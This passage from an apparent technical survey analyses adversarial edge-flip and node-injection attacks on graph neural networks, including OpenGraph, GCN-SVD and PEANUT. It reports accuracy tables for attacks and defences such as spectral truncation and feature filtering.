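This is usually a dense matrix of small fractional weights, like LowBlow's, and no set of edge flips can reproduce it exactly. How much a single flip contributes to it depends only on the two vectors' entries at the flipped edge's endpoints, and most of those entries are tiny.

The second reason is that the network may not use all k directions of its input space. If its output depends on only d of them and the attacker cannot control which way the description moves, the part of the movement that affects the output has an average length of at most $\sqrt{d/k}$ times that of the whole movement. With d = 16 and k = 256, that is at most a quarter. An attacker with access to the network's gradients can remove this protection by aiming at the directions that affect the output.

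OpenGraph also ignores some leading components. It adds the left and right singular vectors of each component, and when the eigenvalue is negative, the two vectors are opposites and cancel. Kumar and Mishra miss this because they treat the two vectors as always equal.

Kumar and Mishra attacked OpenGraph through its edges, adjusting the flips by gradient steps. Differentiating the SVD is unstable, so they held the singular vectors fixed and followed the gradient only through the smoothing that OpenGraph applies afterwards. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that OpenGraph lost when the attack had a 20% budget.

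| Graph | Attack with fixed singular vectors | Metattack | Projected gradient | Random flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteSeer | 17.1% | 26.0% | 23.2% | 10.4% |
| Cora | 3.7% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 8.6% |
| PubMed | 30.4% | – | 63.2% | 5.9% |

The attack made for OpenGraph did worse than two attacks computed on an ordinary GCN, and on Cora it did worse than random flips.

A separate attack accounts for the rotation of the singular vectors. Kumar and Mishra estimated this rotation for each flip with a first-order formula that divides by the differences between eigenvalues. The formula was accurate on an artificial graph with well-separated eigenvalues. On OpenGraph's real data, the typical gap was about 0.0004, so they had to limit the denominators to keep the result finite. This attack removed 15% of OpenGraph's accuracy with a 10% budget and 16% with a 20% budget, compared with 3%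 and 9% for random flips.

Rotating the leading space as far as possible is, however, a poor goal for an attacker. On an artificial graph with four communities, flips chosen to maximise the rotation removed 59% of the model's accuracy, while flips chosen to maximise its errors removed 92.5% with less rotation. The adaptive attack on GCN-SVD instead uses the leading space only to judge which flips will survive, and uses the classification loss to identify which of those are harmful.

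An attack on these descriptions can also be hard to detect. Kumar and Mishra tested detectors that look for descriptions unlike those of the clean graph. Even for direct changes large enough to make the model fail, the best detector scored only 0.72 on OpenGraph, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. They explain that the harmful direction lies within the normal variation of clean descriptions.

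Placing GCN-SVD in front of OpenGraph did not help. With 50 components, it lowered clean accuracy from 60.7% to 41.7% on CiteSeer and from 66.7% to 39.9% on PubMed. Under an edge attack with a 20% budget, the share of accuracy lost on PubMed rose from 17% to 36%. The attack was not designed around the defence, so an adaptive attack could do more damage.

### Adding nodes instead of flipping edges

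An attacker who can create new nodes, such as fake accounts, has another way to affect the leading components. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) adds nodes after training and connects them to the existing ones with weighted edges. Its analysis uses a GCN without the ReLU step, whose output is $Z = N^2 X \Theta$, where N is the normalised adjacency matrix and Θ holds the learned weights.

Let the matrix B hold the weights of the new edges, with one row per existing node and one column per new node. If the new nodes have no features of their own, they act only as relays that carry features from one existing node to another. Two rounds of averaging then change the output by $BB^\top X\Theta$. For a fixed sum of squared edge weights, $\Delta^2$, this change is largest when

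$$B = \Delta\, u\, v^\top,$$

where v is any vector of length one and u is the leading eigenvector of $HH^\top$, with $H = X\Theta$. An attacker who doesn't know Θ can use the model's outputs Z in place of H, which requires a single query.

The vector u comes from the model's outputs, not from the graph. Kohli and Sikdar also tried replacing u with the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix. On Cora, adding 135 nodes connected in this way left accuracy unchanged. Adding the same number with random weights lowered it by 33 points, and the main attack lowered it by 42. One likely reason is that the graph's leading eigenvector can concentrate on a hub and its neighbours, so the new edges affect few other nodes.

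B nevertheless creates leading components of its own. It has rank one, so the new edges on their own have two nonzero singular values, both equal to Δ. With 135 new nodes on Cora, Δ is 25, as large as the leading singular value of a star with 625 edges. The attack removes negative weights before use, which lowers the singular values somewhat, but truncation is still likely to keep these components.

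The table shows accuracy on Cora and gives the number of new nodes as a share of the existing ones. In the rows with a defence, the new nodes have features copied at random from real nodes. The feature filter comes from GCN-Jaccard.

| Defence | No attack | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (new nodes without features) | 86.9% | 86.2% | 45.3% | 28.2% |
| Truncation, r = 20 | 75.8% | 64.0% | 40.9% | 28.8% |
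| Truncation, r = 200 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 48.4% | 28.8% |
| Feature filter, threshold 0.05 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 79.8% |

At 5%, an undefended model attacked with new nodes that had copied features reached 41.2%, so keeping 200 components gained about seven points and keeping 20 gained nothing. At 1%, the truncated models lost 5 and 12 points. The undefended model lost less than one point, but its attacker used nodes without features. The feature filter stopped most of the attack without using the spectrum.

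The budget understates the size of this attack because it limits the sum of squared weights, which lets the attacker use a huge number of weak edges. On Cora, which has about 5,300 edges, 135 new nodes form about 366,000 pairs with the existing ones. At least half of these pairs can keep a positive weight, typically around 0.04. The objection to LowBlow applies here too, except where weighted edges are normal, as in the road networks on which Kohli and Sikdar also tested the attack. A system that accepts only edges of weight 0 or 1 would reject these new edges, and Kohli and Sikdar recommend input checks of this kind. They leave improvements to the version that uses ordinary edges for future work.
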